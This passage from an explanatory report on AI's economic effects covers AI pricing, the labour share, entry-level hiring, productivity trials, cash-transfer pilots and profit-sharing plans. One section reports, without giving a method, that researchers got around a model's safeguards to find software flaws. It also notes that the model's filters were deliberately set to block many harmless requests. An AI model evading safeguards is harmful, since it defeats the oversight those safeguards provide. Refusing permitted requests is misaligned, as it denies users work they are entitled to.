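| Public planner with the same aims, low-paid jobs | $10.70 | $10.00 |
| Public planner with the same aims, high-paid jobs | Under $10.10 | $10.00 |

The profit-seeking company charges less at launch because it still has to compete with people doing the job, but it can raise its price as they leave for other work. In this model, workers who stay earn whatever the AI costs, so their pay falls from $20 to $13.20 under the monopolist and would fall further under a company that charged less. High AI prices protect workers at the expense of customers. In the Anthropic model, by contrast, a monopolist's margin would hold wages down, because workers operate the technology instead of competing with it.

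Concern for the poor hardly changes the prices. Cashiers are among the worst-paid American workers, but the average cashier lives in a household near the middle of the income distribution, and many of the poorest households have no earnings at all. A high price for AI that replaces cashiers would therefore be a poorly targeted way to help the poor. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded monopolist should mostly refrain from using its market power, except perhaps at the very start. They also argue against taxing AI to protect jobs, because a monopolist's price already restricts how much AI is used.

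Both conclusions depend on the monopoly. When Lehr and Restrepo add competitors, prices fall towards cost. Customers then have little more to gain from lower prices, and protecting workers becomes the main reason to depart from the market price. The price war of 2026 suggests that much of the AI market is closer to this competitive case, in which their argument against taxing AI is weaker.

The model also leaves out the cost of developing the AI. A company that sold at cost would have nothing left to pay for training, and one that charged $11.50 might not have enough. The model's long run also takes a long time to reach. Lehr and Restrepo assume that workers leave an affected occupation at 4% a year, so half would still be there after 17 years.

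### Access that money does not buy

Some AI is not available to everyone who can pay for it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released two versions of a successor. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. When Fable 5's filters blocked a request, an older model answered it, so paying customers got a weaker product for some purposes. Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests too.

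Three days after that release, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that, by several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

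The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that their findings revealed no special danger, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls. It had let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 four days earlier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

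The interruption affected only two of Anthropic's models, lasted less than three weeks and probably did little economic damage. But it showed that a foreign company that pays its bills and follows the rules can still lose access overnight because of a decision in which its own government has no say. Riso (2026) draws this lesson for Europe in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*. A country that ran its hospitals or tax office on American AI would face the same risk.

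Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the weaker models that reproduced the Amazon findings. A government can order a company to switch off a service, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Such models therefore give countries outside the United States some protection against losing access, as well as a cheaper option. But their abilities are some months behind those of the leading models, and countries need enough chips to run them.

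It also depends on China, whose companies make the best open-weight models. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Models already released would remain available, but the Chinese government would have more say over whether new ones are released.

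## Jobs and pay since 2022

AI has become much cheaper, but most people still depend on wages to buy everything else. Economists now have about four years of data on jobs and pay since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. National accounts show how income divides between workers and owners, employment records show who has a job, and experiments inside firms show who gets more done with AI. People often use one of these sources to answer questions that call for another.

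### A record low for the labour share

American workers received 52.8% of the value that businesses produced in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share was 52.7% in the third quarter, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

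The figure covers businesses outside farming. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) defines it as pay and benefits as a percentage of value added, which is roughly what businesses sell minus what they buy from other firms. Pay is harder to measure for self-employed people. A plumber who makes $80,000 a year earns some of it by working and some by owning a van and tools, and nobody records the split. So the bureau assumes that an hour of self-employed work earns about as much as an hour of an employee's work.

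Another official measure of workers' share of income was lower, at 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. This measure divides employees' pay and benefits by national income, which includes rents. It counts none of a self-employed plumber's earnings as pay. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from 60%. The level depends on the definition, so only changes within one series mean much.

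*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the bureau's series, in which the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of the fall therefore happened before ChatGPT existed. Barr adds that the decline sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep in the past year, so AI could have contributed to the latest part.

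Some of the decline comes from accounting. For example, a dentist who owns a practice can take the same $200,000 as salary or as profit. Barr says a downward trend remains after adjusting for such differences, and lists three explanations researchers have offered: technology may have reduced the demand for workers, a few firms may have come to dominate their industries, or workers may have lost bargaining power.

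Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist whom Phillips quotes, finds that returns on capital have been unusually high since the pandemic. That fits better with wider profit margins, or with technology that makes capital more useful, than with businesses simply accumulating more machines, because each additional machine should then earn less.

AI probably explains little of the productivity growth behind those profits. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes that growth mainly to older automation, tighter hiring and ordinary investment (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The AI boom can still lower the labour share without replacing any workers, because Nvidia's chips are so profitable that national profits grow faster than national pay when cloud companies buy more of them.

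Average hourly pay kept rising, by 4.2% in the year to the third quarter. Output per hour rose by 2.4%, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by about 1.8%. Labour's share fell because firms' prices rose faster than that. After consumer price inflation, hourly pay rose by 0.7%, much less than output per hour.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known study of AI and American jobs, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by how many tasks a language model could speed up, divided them into fifths, and compared employment in November 2022 and June 2026.

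They found no sign of mass job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that in November Barr likewise described "relatively little displacement" so far, but saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

Since 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations has grown by about 10%.

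Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell because firms hired fewer of them. Since 2022, young workers in both exposed and unexposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. So far, young workers have lost job openings rather than pay, as one would expect if employers are slow to change wages.

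Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the AI, but was flat or rose where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. In occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for handing over tasks, employment was about 10% lower among people aged 22 to 25 and 4% lower among those aged 26 to 30, with little difference among older workers.

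A possible reason is that AI is strongest in textbook knowledge, which is much of what new graduates have to offer. Experienced workers also know things nobody has written down, such as which client will panic if a delivery is late.

People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and the jobs they have lost so far in exposed occupations amount to less than 0.6% of all the jobs in it. But senior accountants start as junior ones, so a lasting fall in junior hiring would eventually reduce the supply of experienced workers too.

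### Denmark and the missing office jobs

A job counts as exposed if AI could affect it, whether or not the employer uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has data on both exposure and use. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. The paper compares how earnings changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't.

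"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", a study of Danish workers, found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large productivity gains. Where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work, so employers got more done without paying more.

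Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Too few people switched to raise average earnings, and chatbots may not have caused the gains, since ambitious people may be quicker both to try new tools and to change jobs. Still, the result partly fits the productivity bandwagon, because a more productive worker may need another job offer to get a raise.

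Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But the Danish decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which is the strongest evidence that AI didn't cause the similar American decline.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report attributes the shortfall to weak hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as only a possible cause.

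The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the 1.9% yearly job growth in finance, information and professional services from 2015 to 2019, and finds a gap of about 3 million jobs, or 8%. If growth had slowed to 1.4% a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the same calculation would give a gap of about 1.7 million. Both estimates show that hiring has been weak, but they don't identify the cause.

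These national figures look worse than the ADP data, in which even the most exposed occupations grew. One reason is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow only firms that stayed in the sample throughout, and firms that survive tend to grow faster.

### Why the studies disagree

Higher interest rates are a rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates are in fields like construction, which AI barely affects. In a sample of firms with records back to 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. That gap barely changes when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept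 widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. However, their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may miss how the latest rate increases affected office work.

The relative decline in exposed jobs since 2022 is too large to be only a correction for firms hiring too many office workers during the pandemic. Exposed jobs did unusually well compared with other jobs in 2020, partly because office workers could work from home while restaurants laid people off. Their lead among young workers peaked at about 13 percentage points and had disappeared by November 2022. A correction should have ended there, but exposed jobs fell another 17 points behind. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations changes little, so layoffs at technology companies can't explain the pattern either.

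Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss, because firms may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements to show that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and hiring. But in the ADP data, the link remains even among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller or receptionist.

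Adjusting for education changes the estimate more. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and in the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation's workforce. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9 points. In a slightly different sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The data can't show whether these smaller estimates are better. They are if young graduates are struggling for a reason other than AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the knowledge that a degree provides, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

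From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true figure could be zero. ADP's clients are larger than the typical firm. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say the difference comes mostly from education, health care and public administration, and partly from revised population estimates. Patterns in government administrative records are broadly consistent with theirs. Even so, the 19% figure may be much too high for the country as a whole.

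The Danish result is also limited because comparing employers that use AI with those that don't misses anything that affects both. A translation agency that never uses AI can lose its customers to a chatbot and stop hiring. A law firm that hasn't adopted AI might hold off on recruiting because it expects to need fewer juniors next year. The comparison wouldn't count either hiring cut as an effect of AI. The Danish data also end in December 2024, and AI systems have since become able to do much longer tasks on their own.

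AI is probably responsible for some of the decline in entry-level hiring, but nobody has shown how much. The decline's age pattern and its link to handing tasks over to AI are hard to explain otherwise. However, the adjustment for education and the national survey make any large estimate hard to trust.

### Who gets more done with AI

Experiments are better at isolating cause and effect, because a company can give an AI tool to some workers and not to others. One well-known early study was close to an experiment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages from 2020. The assistant suggested replies, and the agent decided whether to send them. Agents with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour. The newest and least skilled agents improved by around 30%, while the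 best agents gained little speed and their answers got slightly worse. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience without it.

The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it was passing their skills on to beginners, which is an example of the knowledge channel operating inside a company. The best agents had helped to train a tool that made their own skills less scarce, so they have reason to ask whether they should be paid for their contribution.

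Later trials cover other kinds of work:

| Trial | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, published 2025 | 776 employees working on new products | One person with AI did about as well as a team of two without it |
| Microsoft Copilot, published 2025 | About 7,000 office workers at 66 firms | Users spent two hours a week less on email, but their tasks didn't change much |
| METR, published 2025 | 16 experienced programmers working on their own projects | AI made them 19% slower, though they thought it had made them faster |
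| METR, follow-up in 2026 | Programmers from the first trial, with newer AI | They took about 18% less time, though this could be due to chance |

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites the Procter & Gamble result as a reason to take rapid job losses seriously, since one person with AI could do the work of two. But the participants had only a day, and coming up with ideas is a small part of developing a product. METR's first result is a reason for caution about the Danish survey, because it shows that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In METR's follow-up, many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and held back the tasks for which it would have helped most, so the 18% figure may be too low.

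Beginners don't always benefit most. In a trial of 640 small business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser had no effect on average. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved their results by about 15%, but those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The AI gave both groups similar advice, and the struggling owners asked about harder problems. Customer-support agents, by contrast, got suggested answers to questions that other agents had already answered well.

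The Kenyan trial measured revenue and profit, which for a business owner are close to pay. None of the trials at companies estimated the tool's effect on wages. They would probably have found little, because a company that gives half its staff a new tool for six months has no reason to pay that half more, and wages depend on what other employers offer. The best evidence on pay is therefore still the Danish study, which found no effect on average.

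Firms can stop hiring beginners, as they have in the payroll data, even though beginners often gain most from AI in experiments. Suppose a help desk gets 1,150 questions a day and each agent can answer 10, so it needs 115 agents. If AI lets each agent answer 11.5, it needs only 100. Unless customers start asking more questions, the easiest way to cut 15 agents is to stop replacing those who leave. An experiment that gives AI to existing employees can't detect this, because it doesn't include the people the company didn't hire.

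Human agents had to read and send the 2020 assistant's suggestions, whereas current systems can answer many customers on their own. If beginners mostly answer questions that AI can now handle alone, making them 30% faster doesn't help them much.

### Telling a mild future from an extreme one

According to Tawil, most of the disagreement about AI and jobs comes from different views of how soon AI will be able to do many work tasks reliably and how much new work it will create for people. Dario Amodei expects AI to reach that point quickly and displace workers faster than new jobs appear. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects it to create more opportunities than it destroys. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think businesses will take decades to adopt it.

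The data so far are compatible with all three views. Companies would hire fewer beginners both at the start of a rapid collapse in demand for office work and during a slow adjustment in which they wait to see what AI can do. The labour share has been falling for 25 years and could keep falling with or without AI. High employment isn't very reassuring, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model peak shortly before they collapse. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in only about 1.4% of American paid work in mid-2026, so even a very disruptive technology might not have changed national pay or employment much yet.

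Several other figures should diverge as AI spreads:

| Figure | Latest reading | If the effects stay mild | If they become extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs | 19% below other jobs | The gap levels off | It grows and spreads to people in their thirties and forties |
| Layoffs and departures in exposed jobs | Lower than in 2022 | They stay low | They rise, including among experienced staff |
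| Output per hour | Up 2.4% in a year | It stays near the average of 2.2% since 1947 | It grows much faster for several years |
| Pay in jobs AI can't do yet | Growing about as fast as in exposed jobs | It keeps growing at a similar rate | It pulls far ahead, unless robots can do those jobs too |

Telling the views apart takes at least two of these measures. Rapid growth in output per hour would count against the view that adoption will take decades, but would fit both Amodei's expectations and Andreessen's. Alongside such growth, competition among employers for workers in new occupations would support Andreessen's view, while experienced office workers losing their jobs and taking worse ones would support Amodei's.

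Output per hour is a noisy measure over short periods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then revised the figure to 4.9%. Growth over the full year was half the revised rate. Employment by age may give an earlier warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks it every month. If AI starts to replace experienced workers as well as beginners, the change should appear there well before it appears in national employment.

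## Deliberate ways of sharing the gains: trials and proposals

If AI makes wages less effective at spreading gains, governments and companies could try regular payments, shares in companies or stronger bargaining rights instead. Regular payments have the longest record, because Alaska has made them to nearly all its residents since 1982.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska began receiving large sums of oil money in the 1970s, and state legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters responded by amending the state constitution so that a quarter of certain state revenues, mainly from oil, goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it around the world. Each year the state pays part of the fund's earnings as an equal dividend to everyone who has lived there for a year, including children.

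Alaska's Permanent Fund is now worth $91.9 billion and sent $3.8 billion to the state in its latest financial year, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people qualified in 2026 for a $1,000 dividend and a one-off energy payment of $200. The dividend costs about $600 million, roughly a sixth of what the fund sends to the state. Most of the rest pays for public services.

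Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether the Permanent Fund dividend made Alaskans work less. Nearly everyone in the state gets the dividend, so they could not compare Alaskans who got it with Alaskans who didn't. They built a "synthetic Alaska", an average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington and three other states, weighted to match Alaska's employment before 1982. Over the next 33 years, the share of people with jobs was almost the same in the real Alaska as in the synthetic one. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, and the increase was mostly among married women.

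Studies of lottery winners suggest that Alaska's dividend should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu found no such fall, and they think this is because Alaskans spent the money locally, which created jobs. That is plausible, but their margin of error runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3, so employment may also have fallen as predicted without the study detecting it. The study does rule out a large fall in employment, at least for a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year.

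The dividend has been much less secure than the fund. For decades the state paid the amount set by a formula in state law. In 2016, with oil revenue down and a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of the payment. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", according to infonews.ca.

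Legislators have argued over the amount ever since. For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,650 per person, which would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion. The Juneau Independent reports that the House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000, and that the two chambers settled on $1,200, including an energy payment. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000, or about $3,300 in today's money, according to the Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*.

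Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax, so the fund and oil mainly pay for schools and roads. In *The Friday column*, Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends, puts the formula amount for 2026 at about $3,900. By that figure, the dividend cut cost a family of four $10,800, regardless of income. An income tax that raised the same money would have taken far more from high earners, but they would have had a reason to fight it.

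### A thousand dollars a month

An American trial that ended in 2023 gave a larger payment to far fewer people. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) followed 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Two charities gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000 got $50 a month. The average household had earned about $29,900 in 2019, so the $1,000 payments raised its income by about 40%.

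People who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than those who got $50, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, it earned 28 cents less. The estimated effect on work has grown since the first version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024). The estimated drop in the share of people working or looking for work rose from 2 percentage points in that version to 4.1 in the January 2026 revision, and the estimated loss in yearly earnings rose from $1,500 to $1,800 per person.

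Supporters of such payments had hoped that people would use them to find better jobs or start businesses. Vivalt and colleagues found neither, and could rule out average wage gains of more than 58 cents an hour. Participants spent most of the freed time on leisure. The youngest may have studied more, which CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* emphasises, but the effect on education overall could be due to chance. CBPP also describes Vanessa, a mother who had often started work at 4 a.m. She used the money to cut her hours, look after newborn twins and teach her son to read.

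Participants spent most of the money, mainly on housing, food and cars. In *New Research*, Miller summarises the trial's other papers, which found that savings rose a little but debts rose too, so net worth hardly changed. Stress and food shortages eased in the first year, but the improvement then faded. Physical health did not improve.

Other trials have had less consistent results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 122 American pilots since 2017. Across the 30 randomised trials with published results on jobs, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but most of these trials were small and lost track of many participants. In the four largest, employment fell by 3.2 percentage points.

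So unconditional cash does make people somewhat better off, and it makes them work somewhat less. Today the lost work matters because somebody else has to produce what the recipients buy. Under full automation it would matter very little, so these trials are most useful for judging the years before then. They also don't test the hardest part of a national scheme, which is getting taxpayers to agree to keep paying for it, because donors supplied the money.

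### Taxing capital and AI

Trammell and Patel think that under full automation, only a worldwide tax on capital, at rates that rise with wealth, could stop inequality from growing without limit. Even a flat 1% tax on the roughly $170 trillion that American households own would raise $1.7 trillion a year, or about $6,300 per adult, if nobody hid or moved their wealth.

Some proposals would tax large inheritances most heavily and top up small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend before they died, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would harm growth even less. But an owner who reinvested everything would pay nothing for decades and would own more of the economy each year.

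The main weakness of a capital tax is that capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. Existing buildings and machines stay where they are, but the investor invests all new earnings in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it as the high-tax country after a little more than eight years. If robots that build robots earn 100% a year, it takes about seven months. Firms today also need skilled workers nearby, which keeps many of them in high-tax countries, but robot factories could go anywhere, including international waters.

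Owners can't move land abroad to avoid tax, but natural resources earn only about 5% of income, so taxing them can't raise more than that. Another partial answer is to tax companies where their customers live. The tax lawyer David Gamage proposes this in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), a collection of other people's policy ideas. Moving its data centres abroad would then not lower a company's tax bill, as long as it still needed to sell to people in countries that tax it.

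Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest changing what governments tax as AI takes over more of the economy. While people still do most of the buying, a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell would work much like a sales tax. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, sales to people would be too small a tax base. Governments might then have to tax chips and other computing equipment, even though this would discourage investment, because there might be nothing else left to tax.

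A token tax would raise very little now. OpenAI and Anthropic together sell roughly $105 billion of AI a year. A 10% tax on those sales would come to $39 a year per American adult, and other countries would want the part their own citizens paid. The tax would also push buyers towards running open-weight models on their own machines, where nobody counts the tokens.

### A public fund that owns shares

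A government that owns part of AI companies gets a share of their profits without taxing them. Anthropic's list of ideas for fast-moving scenarios includes national wealth funds with stakes in AI and a British proposal for an "AI Bond" that would invest in AI and spread the returns across the country.

Suppose the United States set up a fund that held 10% of all listed American shares. At a total value of $70 trillion, close to recent levels, the fund would own $7 trillion, or about $26,000 for each of 270 million adults. If it paid out only what it earned above inflation, it could keep going forever. The yearly payment per adult would then depend on the value of the shares and on what they earn:

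| Value of all listed shares | 2% return | 4% return | 8% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 trillion (about today's) | $520 | $1,040 | $2,070 |
| $210 trillion (three times as much) | $1,560 | $3,110 | $6,220 |
| $700 trillion (ten times as much) | $5,190 | $10,370 | $20,740 |

At today's prices and a 4% return, the payment would be about the same as Alaska's dividend. To pay everyone the $1,000 a month that the cash trial paid, the market would have to grow almost twelvefold. That much growth is conceivable under full automation, but until then the fund would supplement wages and come nowhere near replacing them.

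Getting the shares is the difficult part. Buying them would cost about as much as the federal government spends in a year. If it borrowed the money at 2% above inflation, half of the $1,040 would go on interest. The government could instead require each company to issue the fund one new share for every nine existing shares. That would cost the government nothing, but it amounts to a one-off 10% tax on shareholders, who would fight it. The fund would also miss most of the growth of companies that stay private.

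A fund this large would also have 10% of the votes at every listed company, and politicians might use them to reward friends or protect jobs in their districts. Giving up the votes would prevent that, but then the public would have no say in how the companies used AI. Legislators can also spend the money on something else, as they did in Alaska.

### Giving people their own capital

Shares in people's own names would be harder for legislators to divert. In *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Girishankar (2026) calls for an "AI Homestead" policy, a "wages-to-wealth ladder" for the middle class. It would help people learn new skills, move to where the jobs are and start businesses. It would also treat data as an asset and give communities access to computing power.

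The AI Homestead's name recalls the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave settlers 160 acres if they farmed them for five years. The land was valuable to a family with no money because the family could work it. Most of what the AI Homestead offers also depends on the recipient's work for its value. A course in running AI tools or a cheap hour of computing helps someone whose own work adds something, but would lose most of its value if machines needed no human help. The policy therefore suits an economy in which AI does part of the work, and is much weaker under full automation.

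Shares would keep their value in both cases, but people have to get them and hold on to them. When Russia privatised its state companies in 1992, it gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply. Trammell and Patel foresee the same problem under full automation, when someone who had spent their capital could never earn it back. They suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people may spend it, which would make private property more like a state pension.

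### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

AI companies have made proposals of their own. In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework for the United States that ties the response to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, training grants, temporary top-ups for people who have to take worse-paid jobs |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, basic payments for people who have used theirs up, rules or incentives to slow job losses |
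| Above any past peak | Lasting income support, new taxes, and possibly a basic income or public funds that own AI shares |

The investment accounts come first because they need time to grow. The federal government already opens accounts for newborns, and Anthropic would extend them to young workers, then to people in jobs that AI threatens, and eventually to all working-age adults. It would also let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. At a 4% annual return after inflation, $10,000 becomes about $21,900 in twenty years but only about $12,200 in five. According to the framework, such accounts couldn't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

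Anthropic is vaguest about the worst case. It names possible taxes, including ones on its own product, but says it isn't ready to recommend any. It says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but does not give a number. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $350 million for research and a fellowship programme, about $1.30 per American adult.

The unemployment rate may also be a poor trigger. It leaves out people who give up looking for work and people who keep their jobs at much lower pay. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues' model, if wages adjusted at once, office workers' pay could fall steeply with hardly any of them unemployed, so the framework's stronger measures might never start. Even in the main version of that scenario, unemployment would rise only enough to trigger the middle level. The framework also has governments watch wages and the labour share, but it sets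 no trigger levels for them. Adding these would be an easy improvement.

### Unions and shorter hours

In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, Baker (2026) thinks most of these proposals seek new ways to do what the United States has done before. Baker, an economist on the American left, doubts that AI will bring a productivity boom. But he points out that most Americans shared in the gains when productivity grew about 3% a year after the Second World War, and they could do so again if a boom came. He credits unions above all and wants to rebuild them.

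Baker blames the law for the decline of American unions. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets states free workers from paying for the union that represents them, and companies that illegally fire organisers face trivial penalties. He argues that technology can't be the main cause because Canada has a similar economy and its unions have declined far less. The comparison with Canada is strong, but the act explains less of the decline, since American unions stayed near their peak for some twenty years after Congress passed it.

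Baker would copy the Canadian rule that sends an employer and a new union to arbitration if they can't agree on a first contract. He would also raise the minimum wage, which would be close to $28 an hour if it had kept up with productivity since 1968. He would shorten the working week too, noting that 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week are the same amount of work as 300 million jobs at 20.

People who work half as many hours need twice the hourly pay to keep their income. If output per hour grows 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years, so workers could then halve their hours without losing income if they got the full gain. If AI replaced half of the work within five years, hourly output in the remaining jobs might not grow nearly fast enough.

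All of Baker's measures work through jobs, so their effect depends on how much employers need workers. A $28 minimum wage also makes a machine that costs $15 an hour more attractive, much as high earnings in the 1790s made it worth developing a power loom. In the mild future Baker expects, his plan may do more than any of the other proposals, because it raises pay directly and needs no new tax. It would do little for people whose employers could replace them all.

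### OpenAI's capped profit

Companies can also promise to share their profits. OpenAI made the most ambitious such promise. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 but needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

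OpenAI weakened the promise before paying anything under it. In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times within ten years. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still dropped the caps. It said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but no longer did now that there were many. Investors had also pressed for the change, and the Japanese company SoftBank made part of a planned investment depend on it.

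The new structure took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. It appoints the company's directors. The foundation's percentage stake shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares, unless the foundation gets some of them. It has promised to spend an initial $25 billion on health research and protecting society from AI's risks.

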